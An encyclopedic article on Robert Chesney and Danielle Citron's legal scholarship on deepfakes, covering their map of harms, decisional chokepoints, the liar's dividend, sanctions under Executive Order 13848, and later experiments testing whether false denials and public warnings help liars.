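# Robert Chesney on deepfakes, the liar's dividend and AI in national security law

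## Who Robert Chesney is and what he and Danielle Citron argued

Robert (Bobby) Chesney is an American scholar of national security law and the dean of the University of Texas School of Law. People outside his field mostly know him for his 2018 and 2019 work on deepfakes with the privacy scholar Danielle Citron. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio clip or video made or altered with machine learning to show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Chesney and Citron wrote the first comprehensive legal account of the technology. They also coined the term "liar's dividend" for one of its odder effects, which is that liars can more easily dismiss a genuine recording once the public knows that anyone can fake one.

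### A career in national security law

Chesney worked on counterterrorism law before he turned to deepfakes. After Harvard Law School he clerked for two federal judges, spent three years at the New York firm Davis Polk, and began teaching at Wake Forest University in 2002. He moved to Texas Law in 2008. His CV on the school's website lists many works on whom a government may detain, and under what law, when its enemy is a terrorist group rather than a state. In 2008 he and Jack Goldsmith of Harvard described how far the criminal and military models of detention had converged. In 2010 and 2011 he wrote two long reports with Benjamin Wittes and others on the Guantánamo habeas cases, in which prisoners asked federal judges to decide whether the government could lawfully hold them. He and his co-authors argued that the judges were in effect making law, because Congress and the president had left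 a gap in it.

He also worked in government from May to August 2009, advising the Justice Department's Detention Policy Task Force, which President Obama had created by executive order.

His other work, on intelligence law and cybersecurity, bears more directly on deepfakes. He sat on advisory boards to the Director of National Intelligence from 2006 to 2013, and in 2012 he published a study of how military and intelligence operations were growing together. He founded the cybersecurity programme at the university's Strauss Center, according to his official biography, Texas Law's *Robert M. Chesney*, and wrote a free casebook on cybersecurity. He succeeded Ward Farnsworth as dean on 1 July 2022, according to Texas Law's *Robert Chesney Appointed Dean of the School of Law* (2022), and Texas Law still described him as dean on 1 December 2026.

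Citron is a law professor at the University of Virginia who works on online abuse and privacy. She wrote *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* (2014) and *The Fight for Privacy* (2022), and became a MacArthur Fellow in 2019. She is also vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against sharing intimate images without consent.

Chesney and Citron do not indicate which of them contributed which ideas to their joint papers. Their careers would fit a division in which Chesney contributed the material on spies and soldiers and Citron the material on victims of fake pornography.

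### Lawfare, Texas Law and the debate on AI

Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes started the website Lawfare in September 2010. Wittes (2010), in *Welcome to Lawfare*, announced a blog about how measures to protect the country interact with its laws. At first it covered Guantánamo, drone strikes and surveillance, and its readers were a fairly small group of government lawyers. Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes (2021), in *September 11 and the History of Lawfare*, recalled that the writers moved into other subjects without anyone planning it, first the Snowden leaks and cybersecurity, then Russian interference in the 2016 election. By 2021 the founders considered disinformation one of the site's proper topics.

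Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025), in *Lawfare Presents*, launched *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI policy, in July 2025 as a joint project of Lawfare and Texas Law. Its first episode covered the collapse of a proposed federal AI moratorium. The podcast was still running in autumn 2026, when the episodes on its Lawfare page included one on how the AI company Anthropic might keep its safety commitments after going public.

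Kevin Frazier, who directs Texas Law's AI Innovation and Law Program, and Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota host the show, not Chesney. Chesney hosts the *National Security Law Podcast* with the law professor Steve Vladeck, and Lawfare disclaims any editorial control over that podcast on its page for it. Frazier and Chesney launched the AI program together in 2025. Frazier called it "emphatically not fear-based" in Texas Law's *Building the AI Future* (2025), but his description isn't evidence that Chesney has had second thoughts about deepfakes.

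As dean, Chesney has written under his own name about AI mostly as it affects the training of lawyers. In *AI and Legal Education*, a memo to his faculty, Chesney (2026) argued that students need both practical skill with AI and the judgment that good lawyers have always needed. He reported that the school had almost entirely stopped giving take-home exams, because nobody can reliably prevent unsupervised students from using AI, and urged colleagues to spend more class time on sustained questioning. He also mentioned that he no longer teaches.

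### Six papers in two years

Chesney and Citron (2018) published the first version of their deepfake argument, *Deepfakes*, on Lawfare on 21 February 2018, soon after face-swapped celebrity pornography made the news. It was the first of six pieces, and it outlined the harms to individuals and to national security. It also warned about one possible remedy, a commercial service that would record a client's whole life to disprove fakes.

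- July 2018: a draft law review article, which expanded the essay into a full survey of harms and remedies.
- October 2018: *Disinformation on Steroids*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, which concentrated on foreign relations, defence and intelligence.
- December 2018: an essay for the January/February 2019 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, which took the same themes to a wider foreign-policy readership.
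- 2019: a foreword in the *Maryland Law Review*, which introduced a symposium on the subject.
- December 2019: the finished article in the *California Law Review*, Chesney and Citron (2019), *Deep Fakes*, which is the fullest statement of the argument.

The article repeats much of the essay. Nine imagined scenarios from 2018, including a faked bribe, police shooting and missile warning, reappear nearly word for word, and the article adds two more. Its new material includes a section on the benefits of deepfakes, an account of the technology, an explanation of why fakes spread so easily online, and a long discussion of American free speech law.

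The most consequential change concerns disbelief. In the essay, Chesney and Citron already worried that the public might become "more willing to disbelieve true but uncomfortable facts", because awareness of deepfakes would give people an excuse to ignore evidence they disliked. But the essay doesn't use the phrase "liar's dividend", and it describes this bias in the audience without really discussing liars who might use it. In the article, Chesney and Citron argue that a guilty person can deliberately exploit the bias.

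### The technology, and why they expected it to spread

The word "deepfake" came from pornography, where early users of the software pasted celebrities' faces into sex videos. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron widened it to cover "the full range of hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video, and audio". People had long doctored pictures, but neural networks, programs that adjust many numerical settings as they process examples, could now produce the forgery themselves. Researchers at the University of Washington had trained one on footage of Barack Obama and used it to make him appear to say things he had not said.

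They stressed the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method invented by the researcher Ian Goodfellow. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces samples, such as faces, meant to resemble those in a collection of real photographs, and the discriminator estimates which images are real and which are generated. Training uses those estimates to adjust both networks, so that the discriminator catches more fakes and the generator gets more of them through. After many rounds, the discriminator may do little better than guess. This complicates automated detection, because a forger can use a good detector as the next discriminator. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image, have since replaced GANs in most image and video generation.

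Chesney and Citron concluded that the capacity to make deepfakes would spread rapidly whatever anyone did to safeguard it. They drew on *The Future of Violence*, a book by Wittes and Gabriella Blum, in arguing that dangerous technologies tend to spread, and do so slowly only when they depend on a scarce input that a government can control. Control works best when that input is physical, like the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. Deepfakes depend on knowledge. To contain it, the people who have it must guard against theft, espionage and careless disclosure, and must also want to keep it secret, whereas academics want to publish and companies want to sell.

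Chesney and Citron could already point to some evidence. FakeApp, a free program, let amateurs swap faces in videos. A *New York Times* reporter used it to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt, with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, but the result was only semi-realistic. He needed help from someone with experience to make a convincing video of himself as the television host Jimmy Kimmel. Few people had that skill in 2018, and the argument was partly a prediction that software would make it unnecessary.

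Social media had also removed lack of data as an obstacle to making deepfakes of many private people. The Obama demonstration relied on plentiful footage of a president, but one user of the chat service Discord said he had made a "pretty good" fake sex video of a former schoolmate from about 380 photographs on her Instagram and Facebook accounts. The argument holds less well for building the tools than for using them. Training a large video generator takes many specialised chips, which are physical and expensive, but people can use the finished product without owning them.

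### Why fakes travel

Cheap forgery would matter less if nobody saw the results. Chesney and Citron named three things that carry fakes to large audiences.

The first amplifier Chesney and Citron described is the information cascade. People cannot check everything, so they rely on what others seem to have established and pass it on, and each repetition makes the claim look better supported than it is. The second is people's attraction to negative and novel claims. Chesney and Citron cited a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that falsehoods were 70 per cent more likely than accurate news to be retweeted. People caused the gap, since bots spread true and false stories at the same rate. The third is the filter bubble, in which users and ranking algorithms together surround each person with agreeable material. In a study of Facebook users, those who had read a piece of fake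 news almost never read the fact-check that might have corrected it.

All of this research was about ordinary false news, not deepfakes. Chesney and Citron inferred that convincing video would spread at least as well, which seems reasonable.

Their opening example shows the process with a cruder fake. Emma González survived the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018 and became a prominent campaigner for gun control. A *Teen Vogue* video showed González tearing up a large paper target. Someone altered a still from it to replace the target with the US Constitution and passed the picture off as real, and it went viral. A doctored video followed, and the actor Adam Baldwin sent it to a quarter of a million Twitter followers.

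Many people believed the fakes, but Chesney and Citron gave three reasons why the harm stayed limited. The genuine image was already circulating widely, so anyone could compare the two. Journalists were following the Parkland students closely and debunked the forgery. The fakes were also poorly made. Better software removes only the last of these protections. The other two depended on González being famous and on an original image existing, and a private person placed in a wholly invented scene has neither.

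### The map of harms

Chesney and Citron argued against banning deepfakes outright, partly because the technology has beneficial uses. It could let a person with a paralysing disease speak again in their own voice, bring a dead actor back to the screen, or let a law teacher rewrite the dialogue of a war film to pose a new legal problem.

They sorted the harms to individuals into exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation means taking something from the victim. A blackmailer can threaten to release a fake, and a fraudster can demand ransom with a video of a kidnapping that never happened. It also covers sexual abuse. One forum for fake celebrity sex videos had drawn more than 100,000 users before it closed, and Chesney and Citron expected most victims of such videos to be women. Sabotage means damaging the victim's prospects. In their example, a rival releases a compromising fake of a young athlete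 just as a professional draft begins. Cautious teams pick someone else, and proving the forgery a day later does not restore the athlete's lost place or the money that went with it.

The harms to society come under nine headings:

- distortion of democratic debate
- manipulation of elections
- erosion of trust in institutions
- deeper social divisions
- danger to public safety
- damage to diplomacy
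- damage to national security
- damage to journalism
- the liar's dividend

Some of these harms had precedents that didn't involve deepfakes. Chesney and Citron recalled that Russia's Internet Research Agency had invented a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Neither story got far, because neither had evidence behind it. They asked what would have happened if the Ebola hoax had come with a convincing recording of the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calling for a cover-up. They also feared that a newsroom might broadcast a fake planted to discredit it, or hold back a true and urgent recording in case it was such a fake.

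The nine categories of harm overlap. A fake video of a police officer shooting an unarmed man could inflame social divisions, start a riot and destroy trust in the police at once. Chesney and Citron did not rank the categories by likelihood or size, so the list is more useful for identifying possible harms than for predicting them.

Chesney and Citron treated the liar's dividend as different in kind from the other eight harms, which arise when people believe a fake. A liar can benefit from it without making a fake, as long as the audience knows that fakes exist and is ready to doubt a real recording.

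## Elections, war and foreign governments

### Decisional chokepoints

A fake can do lasting harm even if everyone later learns that it is false, if it appears just before an irreversible decision. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron call the short period in which people make such a decision a decisional chokepoint. One of their two examples is a young athlete smeared at the start of a professional draft.

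The other is a damaging fake about a candidate on the eve of an election. The forger has to time the release carefully. If the recording comes out too early, the candidate's staff and the press can expose it before people vote, and if it comes out too late, few voters see it. Early and postal voting make the timing harder, because many people have already voted by the last night.

Chesney and Citron use the French presidential election of 2017 as their model case, although it involved no deepfakes. By their account, Russian operatives stole many messages and documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some to look incriminating, and released them shortly before the vote alongside hostile commentary. The operation failed, mostly because of the attackers' own mistakes. They left traces that made the attack easy to attribute, the documents contained little that would shock anyone even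 after being altered, and the timing gave the campaign and journalists a chance to find the flaws. Macron's staff had also planted false documents in their own systems, so that nobody could be sure which leaked papers were real.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the magazine Majalla reprinted as *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*, also credits a French law that prohibits election coverage in the 44 hours before a vote. This is slightly at odds with the article, which credits the media with exposing the flaws. A coverage ban stops broadcasters from repeating a smear but also from debunking it, so whether it helps the victim depends on how far the smear can spread without them.

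A forger with a deepfake would not have been limited to dull material. Chesney and Citron imagined a video in which Macron seemed to admit to corruption, released on social media 24 hours before the vote, too late for anyone to debunk it. Decoy documents would have been little use against it, since the forger wouldn't have needed to steal anything. But Macron won the run-off by about 66 per cent to 34, so even an excellent fake would have had to change millions of votes to alter the result.

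Chesney and Citron still expected that well-executed and well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". They set no date, so no number of failed fakes can refute the prediction. Confirming it would also be hard, because it would require showing that a fake changed enough votes to overcome the winner's margin. They also made the weaker prediction that fakes would more often make an election look illegitimate, whoever won.

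### Soldiers, spies and diplomats

Chesney and Citron compared deepfakes to older wartime deceptions, such as the Allied effort to mislead Germany about the D-Day landings. They expected fakes to matter most where troops operate among civilians, as American forces did in Iraq and Afghanistan. Insurgents could circulate a fake video of American soldiers killing local people and insulting Islam, which might provoke a civilian, or even a soldier of the host country, to attack the nearest Americans. Insurgents could also make a dead or captured leader appear alive and free. The American military might use the same methods, for instance to make an insurgent leader seem to be secretly cooperating with the United States.

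The *Foreign Affairs* essay focused more on who would gain from deepfakes. Hollywood studios and rich intelligence agencies could already make convincing fakes, so cheap software would help insurgents and terrorist groups most. The essay also argued that a fake is especially hard to debunk when its audience already distrusts the person it shows, as people living under a foreign army often do.

Chesney and Citron described a political danger to intelligence agencies. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, public alarm about American surveillance put pressure on the government to limit it. A rival state could try to create similar pressure with an invented scandal. It could also steal genuine documents, mix in forgeries and leak a fake recording that seemed to confirm the forgeries. Chesney and Citron took this second scenario from a report by Harvard's Belfer Center.

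Chesney and Citron did not expect capable governments to be easy to fool, because good intelligence agencies can examine a recording before anyone acts on it. But a forger could instead make the public so angry that its leaders could no longer sign an agreement they wanted, which makes a summit another chokepoint. They pointed to the 2017 crisis between Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which hackers may have inflamed by planting invented quotations from Qatar's emir on a Qatari news site, using only text.

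In *Disinformation on Steroids*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chesney and Citron described a less public use of deepfakes. A foreign intelligence service could derail a trade deal by privately giving a head of government a recording in which American officials seem to insult that leader. The target might not have the latest detection software, and journalists would have no chance to check the recording. Most research on deepfakes concerns those that circulate in public, so outsiders probably know least about this scenario.

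### What has happened since

The first prominent wartime test of a deepfake came in March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers posted a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website that appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head didn't fit the body and the voice was wrong. Ukrainian officials had already warned the public to expect such a fake, and Zelensky soon posted a genuine video dismissing it. Some viewers may have believed the forgery briefly, but Ukraine's army kept fighting, so its failure is clearer than in most of these cases. But the forgery was poor, and Zelensky had the whole country's attention. A better fake of an officer cut off from headquarters might have been more effective.

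The Slovak election of 30 September 2023 came closer to what Chesney and Citron feared. Two days before the vote, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both said it was fake. Slovakia has a moratorium on campaigning just before an election, similar to the rule that may have protected Macron, but here it made the clip harder to rebut.

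Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five points, and some commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung the election. Many Slovaks heard the clip, but nobody knows how many believed it, or how many of those would otherwise have voted for Šimečka. In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that commentators had neglected the conditions that made Slovakia receptive to such a clip, including politicians who spread disinformation themselves and low trust in institutions.

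Dozens of countries voted in 2024, and researchers who counted the fakes found fewer than the warnings had suggested. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases that *Wired* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and thought that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, including 16 in Britain, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. These counts are good evidence that public deepfakes were not widespread, but weaker evidence about persuasion, because neither study measured how people voted after seeing a fake.

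The American examples from that year look similar. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) list robocalls in which Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote, an image of Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam and endorsing Donald Trump, and fake photographs of Trump among Black supporters. Fact-checkers debunked the photographs, and Swift later endorsed Kamala Harris. The consultant behind the robocalls faced criminal charges and a large fine. The calls may have kept some people at home, but Biden still won the New Hampshire primary easily.

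In June 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style to privately contact at least three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, partly through the messaging app Signal. The State Department warned its diplomats in a cable, and an American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had been unsuccessful. This is only mildly reassuring, because a minister who fell for such a message would have good reason not to mention it, so failures are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

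The same month, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos of the fighting had together drawn more than 100 million views. Many of the fake videos showed destruction that had not happened. The view count is better evidence that the videos spread widely than that they deceived people, because viewers may not have believed what they saw, and most were far from the war with no military decision to make.

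Some recent operations have relied more on text than on recordings. The Record reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had said it banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. OpenAI can examine what its users generate, but it can't tell from their accounts how many readers believed it. The denials show that governments took some of the Russian claims seriously, but they don't show that anyone changed a policy because of them.

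### Have societies adapted?

Jeffrey Westling, a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, doubted the more alarming predictions from the start. Westling (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, a statement to the House Intelligence Committee, compared deepfakes with Photoshop. When Adobe released it in 1990, *Newsweek* predicted that governments with something to hide would no longer need to worry about photographers. He argued that this hadn't happened because people learned what the software could do. They laughed at clumsy edits and debated deliberate ones, such as *Time* magazine's darkened cover photograph of O. J. Simpson. News organisations, which needed their readers' trust, adopted rules against altering pictures, and the *Los Angeles Times* fired a photographer who had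 combined two images from Iraq.

He also doubted that realism matters as much as Chesney and Citron assumed. He argued that people judge a post largely by who shared it and whether it suits what they already think, and that a crude fake can meet both conditions. He cited Trump supporters who insisted that a photograph of the 2017 inauguration showed a fuller crowd than it did, although they could compare it with other pictures. He also reported that people liked and shared the fake image of Emma González, Chesney and Citron's opening example, about 5,000 times before fact-checkers exposed it, while a single tweet exposing it drew more than 350,000 likes and shares.

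Westling conceded that people would suffer harm while society adjusted, and he wanted Congress to shorten that period by educating the public. Diamantis and his co-authors have since made a similar case about courts, which have long dealt with lying witnesses and doctored photographs by asking where evidence came from and letting the other side challenge it. They expect jurors to become shrewder about video in the same way, even if fakes become impossible to detect.

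The philosopher Regina Rini has the best answer to the Photoshop comparison, though she wasn't replying to Westling. When photographs became easy to alter, people could still rely on video and audio. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," she said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she wasn't sure there was another ledge below. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini argues that recordings not only settle individual disputes but also give people a reason to describe events accurately, because they know a recording may exist. On this view, society adjusted to Photoshop partly because it still had recordings to rely on, and deepfakes now weaken that evidence.

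The elections of 2023 and 2024 fit Westling's account fairly well, at least for fakes aimed at the general public. His account is weaker at a chokepoint, where a voter on the night before an election or a commander under fire may not have time to check who published a video. His preferred remedy, public education, also increases the liar's dividend.

### Acting against foreign forgers

Courts can do little about a forger who works for a foreign intelligence service and never visits the United States. Chesney and Citron therefore considered three tools that don't depend on an arrest.

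The first is military force. In an armed conflict, American forces could respond to an enemy's deepfakes as they would to any other enemy information operation. They could break into the computers that produced the fakes, capture the people responsible, or bomb the building. The laws of war still apply, so an attack must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Legal and diplomatic considerations may also rule out an operation if the servers are in a third country, as the Islamic State's often were.

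Covert action doesn't require an armed conflict. The term covers government activity intended to influence events abroad without the government's role being apparent or acknowledged. Chesney and Citron suggested that American agents could secretly sabotage a foreign forger's software, perhaps by slightly altering the neural networks. They noted that the governing statute requires covert action to comply with the Constitution and American statutes but doesn't mention international law, and that many people suspect the government treats this omission as permission. The statute also requires the president to approve each operation in a written finding and report it to Congress's intelligence committees, and it bars covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion. An agency therefore couldn't respond to a foreign forgery with a secret counter-campaign aimed at American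 voters.

Military cyber operations can partly fill the gap between the two. In their Council on Foreign Relations brief, Chesney and Citron cited a 2018 defence law clarifying that US Cyber Command could use offensive operations against foreign information campaigns. *The Washington Post* later reported that the command had cut off internet access at Russia's Internet Research Agency on the day of the 2018 midterms. Such operations are the only one of these responses that can work during a chokepoint itself, but the command has to know in advance whom to target.

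Economic sanctions are the most public of the three. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president impose them after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. President Obama declared such an emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015, in Executive Order 13694 (misprinted in the article as 13964). After the 2016 election, he extended the order to people who used cyber means to steal or alter information to interfere with elections.

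The order clearly covered the Russian agencies that hacked the Democratic National Committee, but less clearly the Internet Research Agency, which mainly spread lies on social media. The Trump administration sanctioned the agency under the order in March 2018, but the Treasury also cited stolen personal information, so it remained unclear whether lying alone would have been enough. To remove the doubt, Chesney and Citron recommended declaring a new national emergency that would cover foreign attempts to put false information into American political debate, whether or not hacking was involved.

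President Trump signed *Executive Order 13848* on 12 September 2018, less than two months after Chesney and Citron posted a draft of *Deep Fakes* online. The dates alone don't show that the draft influenced the order. Good Morning America reported that John Bolton, then the national security adviser, said members of Congress had made suggestions for it. In the finished article, Chesney and Citron still call for a new national emergency and count those in force in the summer of 2018, so they apparently didn't update the passage.

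The order gave them much of what they wanted. It applies to "covert, fraudulent, deceptive, or unlawful" acts meant to influence an election, and it doesn't require hacking. But it is narrower than their proposal. It covers only federal elections, so a fake meant to start a riot between elections would fall outside it unless it was also meant to influence a vote. It is also limited to foreign governments, including foreign political parties, and people acting for them, so it would not cover a foreigner who makes a deepfake independently.

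The Treasury twice told Congress that it had sanctioned nobody under the order, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *Election “Emergency” Order Again Yields No Culprits*. The Treasury has since used the order several times, including on 31 December 2024 over deepfakes.

In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the Treasury Department accused the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow of directing and paying for deepfakes about candidates in that year's election, with funding from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The centre had built its own server for its AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked them, and its network included at least 100 websites, many imitating real news outlets. It had also manipulated a video to support baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. The Treasury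 did not estimate how many Americans believed the false material.

The case also shows how little sanctions can do at a chokepoint. These came eight weeks after the vote. They block property in the United States and dealings with Americans, which may have little effect on an organisation based in Moscow, and both the GRU and the centre's founder, Aleksandr Dugin, were already under American sanctions. They probably help most by discouraging the people outside Russia whom such operations rely on, since the Treasury said the GRU had also paid helpers in the United States.

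On 31 August 2026 Trump extended the emergency for another year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Foreign Interference* (2026). The original order acknowledged that there was no evidence of a foreign power altering the outcome or the vote count in any American election, and the White House's 2024 notice of the same name repeated this. The 2026 notice omits the statement but contains no evidence that an outcome has been altered.

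Executive Order 13848 also requires the Director of National Intelligence to assess foreign interference within 45 days after each federal election. For the midterms of 3 November 2026, the deadline is 18 December. A second report, due 45 days after the first, must assess whether interference damaged voting systems, the count, or the computer systems of parties and campaigns. The order doesn't require anyone to estimate how many voters a fake persuaded, so even full compliance wouldn't show whether a deepfake had changed the result of a close race.

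## The liar's dividend

Unlike fakes aimed at voters and soldiers, the liar's dividend depends on disbelief.

### What the term covers

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron describe two ways the technology helps people deny the truth. The first is for a guilty person to fabricate evidence that contradicts an accusation, such as a video that seems to provide an alibi. They thought this risky because someone might expose the forgery, but less risky where journalists aren't involved and nobody else is likely to have the technical skill to detect it.

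The liar's dividend is the benefit a liar gets from calling a genuine recording a deepfake. Chesney and Citron argue that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. If they are right, warning people about deepfakes, as their own article does, also helps liars.

The liar's dividend differs from general distrust of the media, because a person can distrust journalists and still believe a video. Chesney and Citron did expect the dividend to grow with that distrust, which they thought President Trump had encouraged with the phrase "fake news". The dividend also differs from calling a written report fake news, because readers of a report always had to take the writer's word for it. And some people who call a genuine recording fake are mistaken rather than lying. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of deepfaking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping, but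 forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

The argument for the dividend has four premises. People know that convincing fakes are possible. This knowledge makes them less confident in genuine recordings. An accused person can easily exploit their doubt, since a denial doesn't have to explain who made the supposed fake or how. Finally, the audience supports the person more, or at least punishes them less, than it would have without the denial.

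### How much doubt is reasonable

People should trust recordings somewhat less once fakes are common. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, shows how much less. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Suppose a viewer thinks a mayor is as likely to have taken a bribe as not, which means odds of 1 to 1. Then a video appears to show the mayor taking the money. Under Bayes' rule, the viewer should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely such a video is to appear if the bribe happened than if it didn't. When fakes are very rare, the ratio might be 100, so the odds become 100 to 1 and the viewer should be about 99 per cent sure that the mayor took the bribe. If fakes become common enough to cut the ratio to 4, the odds become 4 to 1 and the viewer should be only 80 per cent sure.

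That fall from 99 to 80 per cent is warranted because the video is weaker evidence than before. A guilty mayor benefits from the fall even though nobody has reasoned badly. Doubt is excessive when the actual frequency of fakes does not justify it. A viewer who goes back to 50 per cent doubts too much, because that treats the video as worthless. So does a viewer who falls to 80 per cent after reading alarming articles, when fakes are still rare enough to keep the ratio at 100.

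The mayor's denial should make little difference. A denial is evidence of innocence only if innocent people deny the accusation more often than guilty people do, and most people would deny this one, guilty or innocent. Further evidence can restore much of the lost confidence. If an independent witness gives testimony that is ten times as likely if the bribe happened as if it didn't, the combined ratio rises from 4 to 40, and the viewer should be nearly 98 per cent sure that it happened.

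*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses similar reasoning to define the dividend as one minus the credibility of a genuine recording that has no digital signature. In the example with a ratio of 4, the dividend would be 20 per cent. Because this definition includes justified doubt, it is useful for measuring what a liar gains but not for judging whether the public has become too sceptical.

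### Do audiences reward a false denial?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) reported the first experimental evidence in *The Liar's Dividend*. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults real stories about insensitive or embarrassing remarks by four former politicians, two from each party. All five experiments used written stories, but in two of them some participants saw the video instead. Some participants then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician, while others read none.

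The researchers tested two kinds of false denial. One, which they call informational uncertainty, suggested that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation. The other, oppositional rallying, blamed the story on the politician's opponents and appealed to loyal supporters.

Against written stories, appealing to uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and rallying supporters raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists consider an effect of 0.2 medium-sized.) In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, against 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial. Even people from the opposing party became less hostile.

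Denials did much worse against video. Three of the four tests found no significant gain, and in the fourth, in November 2022, rallying produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, so the later result might support Chesney and Citron's prediction that the dividend grows with awareness. But the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and recruited people through a different company. The appeal to uncertainty, which seems to depend more directly on awareness of fakes, still produced no significant gain.

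The best evidence for a dividend therefore concerns text, although Chesney and Citron were writing about recordings. Even with text, the gain may come mostly from denial itself and owe little to modern misinformation. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the flat denial by only 0.06, and that smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

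It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. The earlier experiments found no significant fall in belief in the scandal. The last one asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief was 44 per cent without a denial and about 35 per cent with one. General trust in the media was no lower after a denial than when the politician stayed silent, but it was already low, and the experiments tested only brief exposure to such claims.

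Fact-checking may remove the support that politicians gain by appealing to uncertainty. In one experiment, such an appeal raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but the gain disappeared when participants also read a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim. This evidence is weak because the original gain was only borderline significant. Williamson also pointed out in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that all five experiments predate the wide use of convincing AI video.

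*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* reports a later experiment that found a large dividend with video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed German participants a genuine clip of an American state legislator, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words during a speech. The participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

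Participants rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.4 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. Comey's ratings were 4.1 and 3.0. The overall difference is roughly one standard deviation, about five times the average gain that Schiff and colleagues found with text.

The different comparisons probably explain much of this. The video experiments by Schiff and colleagues compared a denial with silence. Grohmann and colleagues compared it only with an apology, which concedes the offence, so their experiment can't separate a reward for lying from a penalty for confessing. They found that the false claim made people more suspicious of the video, but in their analysis this suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the politicians' gain.

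The audience and the scandal may have mattered too. The final sample had 182 people, mostly students, who could not vote for either politician and probably hadn't seen the clips before. Participants in the study by Schiff and colleagues were somewhat familiar with half of the videos, which may have made those videos harder to disown. Slurred speech is also easier to blame on editing than a clear, offensive sentence. So a false denial can work better than a confession even when there is video, but there is little evidence yet that it works better than saying nothing.

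### Do warnings help liars?

Chesney and Citron's claim about education has some experimental support. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow's *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) reports two online experiments run in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfaked version. Above the clip, some in each group also saw a warning that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

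The warning made participants more suspicious of both versions without making them better at detecting fakes. On a seven-point scale, it raised their belief that they were watching a deepfake by 0.5 points when they were and by 0.73 points when they weren't.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the clip might have surprised them. Without a warning, 24 per cent thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35 per cent of those who were warned. The warning also reduced by 14 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so it affected people's beliefs about him as well as about the video.

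These are good tests of whether awareness weakens belief in genuine recordings, but they don't test the whole argument, because no politician in them denied anything. The warning was also alarming and appeared directly above the clip. Its effect might fade if days passed between reading an article about deepfakes and seeing a scandalous video. Ternovski and colleagues cautioned that other kinds of education might not have the same effect.

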